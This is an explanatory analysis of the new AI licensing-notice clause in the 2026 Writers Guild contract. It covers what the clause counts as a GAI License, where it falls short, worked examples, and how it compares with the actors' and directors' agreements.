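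AI was one of the issues in WGA West's negotiations with its own staff union. In *WGAW's Staff Union Negotiations* (2026), management says it offered to guarantee that its use of AI would not reduce the number of staff union jobs. It objected to a staff proposal that it thought could stop it from using software to count calls and emails or assess employees' work. Management also says the staff strike had little effect on the studio talks, because the executives and managers working on them were not in that union.

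The two sides reached a tentative agreement in May, after 79 days. It raised pay by at least 12 per cent over three years and protected staff from being replaced by AI, temporary employees or contractors, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Reaches Tentative Agreement With WGA* (2026). The staff union's bargaining committee recommended that members ratify it.

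## What does the new AI clause require, and what does it leave out?

The 2026 contract changes only Paragraph G of Article 72. The 2023 version gave the Guild a right to regular meetings about AI. The paragraph now also requires a company to tell the Guild when it sells certain licences to train AI systems on scripts. The change grew out of one of the Guild's own proposals, since Item 15 of the signed memorandum, published by the WGA, labels it "WGA Proposal No. 39". The memorandum does not show what the Guild first asked for.

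| Subject of Paragraph G | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings about a company's use of AI | At least twice a year, if the Guild asks | Unchanged |
| Licences to train AI | Nothing | Written notice of a "GAI License", and a meeting if the Guild asks |
| Federal labour law | The Guild waives no rights | Neither the Guild nor a company waives any rights |

### What counts as a GAI License

A company owes notice only if the licence meets every condition in the definition.

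The reporting duty applies only when a company grants a licence. If a developer copies scripts without asking, there is no licence to report, and the dispute belongs in the courts. The paragraph uses the present tense, "grants", and does not require studios to report older deals, so it probably doesn't cover licences signed before the contract took effect on 2 May 2026.

The notice requirement covers only licences to a "non-affiliated third party", so it excludes deals within a corporate group, including those between a studio and a technology company that owns it. If Amazon's film studio supplied scripts to Amazon's AI developers, it would owe no notice, even if Amazon then sold the resulting model to the public. Paragraph G does not define affiliation, so a joint venture between a studio and a developer could lead to a dispute.

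The licence must also provide for "compensation to be paid to the Company". A cash fee qualifies, but it is less clear whether shares, computing time or a discount on AI services would. Disney's abandoned deal with OpenAI, for example, offered warrants instead of a cash fee.

For the clause to apply, the developer must be licensing "literary material covered by this Agreement". Scripts written outside the MBA don't count, and a studio might argue that scripts written under earlier versions of the MBA don't either. Paragraph B of the same article, in the WGA's 2023 memorandum, refers to "this or any prior MBA", while the new clause mentions only "this Agreement". The Guild would have good grounds to disagree, because the 2026 contract sets terms for some older work. For example, WGAE explains that it raises the streaming bonus for programmes written under the 2023 contract and released after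 1 January 2027. A rule limited to new scripts would also miss most of what a developer would want from a studio's library.

The purpose must be "to train" a generative AI system that is "public-facing" and "commercially available". A tool built for one studio's internal use is not public-facing. A model that anyone can download for free is harder to classify, because the paragraph defines neither term. "Train" is narrower than Paragraph F, in which the Guild reserved writers' right to object to the use of their material to "train, inform, or in any other way develop" AI. A licence that let a chatbot look up scripts while answering questions, without training on them, would probably not count.

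Finally, the training must be "for the purpose of creating new outputs". This would exclude a system trained only to detect plagiarism, for example. It probably excludes little else, since generative AI by definition produces content.

### What the company has to do

The company must give the Guild written notice. Paragraph G does not list what the notice must contain, so a studio could argue that it does not have to name the developer, the scripts or the fee. The paragraph also does not state how soon after signing a licence the company must send the notice. Another item in the memorandum lets companies send notices by email and generally treats an email as served on the day it is sent, but it does not set a deadline for sending one.

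If the Guild asks, the company must then meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The contract does not specify whose remuneration. WGA West describes it in its summary for members as remuneration "for writers", which is the more natural reading because the clause uses "compensation" for what the developer pays the studio. Either way, "if any" means that writers could get nothing.

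The company does not need consent from the Guild or the writer for the licence. The clause sets no rate, formula or minimum payment, so a company that sends the notice and attends the meeting has complied even if it refuses to pay writers anything.

The studio also has no duty to tell the writers whose scripts it licensed. The Guild could tell them after receiving notice, since the clause expressly applies confidentiality only to the meeting. But details such as the list of titles might emerge only at the meeting, which is "subject to appropriate confidentiality agreements". The clause doesn't define "appropriate".

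The 2023 agreement on streaming viewing figures shows how strict confidentiality terms can be. It let no more than six Guild representatives see the figures, and the Guild could give members only industry-wide summaries that identified no programme or company. If studios obtained similar terms for AI licences, a writer might never learn that a developer had paid for their script.

### A worked example

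Suppose that in 2027 a studio licenses 100 scripts, all written under the new contract, to an unrelated AI company for $10 million, or $100,000 a script. The AI company uses them to train a chatbot it sells to the public. The studio must notify the Guild but can keep the whole fee.

Writers of high-budget dramas get a 2 per cent rate from free streaming services. At that rate, the writers in this example would share $200,000, or $2,000 a script. Paragraph G only lets the Guild raise the subject and doesn't give writers a share.

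The table changes one fact at a time.

| Change to the example | Is notice due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The studio trains its own model | No | It grants no licence to a third party |
| The AI company is the studio's affiliate | No | The clause covers only non-affiliated companies; who counts as an affiliate is contestable |
| The AI company builds a private model for one studio | Probably not | The model is not public-facing; a later public release would make this contestable |
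| The AI company pays no fee | No | The studio receives no compensation; payment in shares or services is contestable |
| The studio licenses finished footage without the scripts | Contestable | The clause covers "literary material", but the Guild says it includes produced projects |
| The AI company scrapes the scripts without a licence | No | The studio has granted nothing |

A studio that trains its own model could threaten writers' jobs more directly than one that sells scripts to a chatbot company, because it could use the model to develop its own programmes. The Guild can still raise such a model at the twice-yearly meetings, but the company doesn't have to disclose it unasked, as it must with a GAI License.

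If a studio sued an AI company for scraping its scripts and the company paid for permission to keep training on them, the settlement would look much like a GAI License. But if the company paid only for its past copying, the studio could argue that it had settled a claim without licensing anything.

### Scripts or finished programmes?

The Guild's summary applies the new rule to scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts". WGAW repeats that wording on its AI page, while WGAE refers more loosely to "writers' work". The memorandum uses only the term "literary material" and, according to the summary, controls if the two documents are inconsistent.

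Article 72 uses the definition of literary material in Article 1.A.5 of the MBA and treats it as something written. Paragraph E, for instance, concerns software that generates "written material that would otherwise be 'literary material'". The negotiators had another term available for films and programmes, since the sentence on twice-yearly meetings, immediately before the new clause, refers to "motion picture development and production".

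The Guild's broader reading has some support. A finished film contains the writer's dialogue and story, so a developer that trains on the film is arguably using the script as well. Elsewhere, the 2026 memorandum gives television writers the right to a copy of their finished episode, under the heading "Electronic Copies of Produced Literary Material". That suggests the negotiators sometimes thought of an episode as literary material in produced form. But it is only a heading, and the provision itself calls the episode a "television motion picture".

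On the wording alone, the studios have the stronger case, but an arbitrator could reasonably accept the Guild's. The answer matters most for video generators, whose developers need footage more than scripts. Under the narrow reading, a studio could license its entire film library to one of these developers without telling the Guild, unless the deal also included the scripts.

### Rights under federal labour law

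The last part of Paragraph G concerns the Guild's right to information under the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that governs bargaining between unions and private employers. The law generally requires an employer to give a union relevant information that the union needs to enforce a contract. Since 2023, Paragraph G has stated that the Guild does not waive this right by agreeing to meetings. The 2026 version extends the statement to the whole paragraph, including the new rule on licences.

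This lets the Guild check on studios that decide for themselves whether a deal qualifies. If the Guild heard that a studio had licensed its library, it could request the agreement to see who was paying and for what. The studio might object that the request was irrelevant or the terms confidential, and the Guild might then have to take the dispute to the federal labour board or an arbitrator.

The new contract adds that the companies do not waive their rights under the same law, but it does not list those rights. This sentence probably helps a studio argue that discussing payment at a meeting does not oblige it to bargain over it. The duty to bargain is stronger than a duty to discuss because each side must negotiate in good faith, though neither has to make a concession.

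### How the directors' and actors' contracts compare

SAG-AFTRA (the actors' union) and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) reached their own four-year deals after the writers did. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes a nearly identical clause for actors. It too applies to paid licences to non-affiliated companies for public, commercial AI systems, and leads to a confidential discussion of "remuneration, if any".

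The main difference is that the actors' rule covers performances in "photography and/or soundtrack". A studio that licensed finished footage would therefore have to notify the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, even if it didn't have to notify the WGA. SAG-AFTRA might then tell the writers about the deal, unless a confidentiality agreement prevented it.

The directors' contract also has a rule on licences. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), by the law firm Jackson Lewis, describes it as a transparency obligation that applies when companies license directors' work to train commercial AI. A news report, *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, adds that studios must "bargain" over any compensation and that the rule is consistent with the writers' and actors' deals. The writers' clause requires only discussion, so the report may be using "bargain"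 loosely.

The actors won more detailed protections on other uses of AI. Their contract defines a "synthetic" as a character made with generative AI that appears to be a real human performer but is not recognisable as any particular person and has no human voice. Producers agree that they do not intend to put one in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must also give notice and bargain on a strict schedule. If they break these rules, the union can seek damages above what a human performer would have earned in the role.

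The writers' contract has no comparable test for machine-written scripts. The 2023 rules on pay and credit still apply, but they do not require a studio to justify using AI. The directors gained an employer-funded training programme and control over AI-generated footage, according to the DGA (2026).

RedShark News (2026) judged the writers' safeguards "notably weaker" than the actors' and noted that studios need not pay writers when AI companies train on their scripts. The comparison is fair on synthetic performers, but the actors' contract does not guarantee payment for training either.

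### Has anyone used the clause?

WGAW's AI page, updated on 13 November 2026, reports no GAI License notice, no meeting about one and no resulting payment to writers. It also describes the clause inaccurately, omitting the Guild's right to request a meeting and so making the notice itself appear to include "any remuneration for writers".

The page lists no notice, which is weak evidence that no studio has sent one, partly because confidentiality agreements could keep the details of a licence private. It is somewhat better evidence that no studio has agreed to pay writers for AI training, because the Guild would have good reason to publicise the first such payment. Studios may also have had nothing to report if, as the lawyer Jonathan Handel predicted, they are waiting for the courts to rule on fair use.
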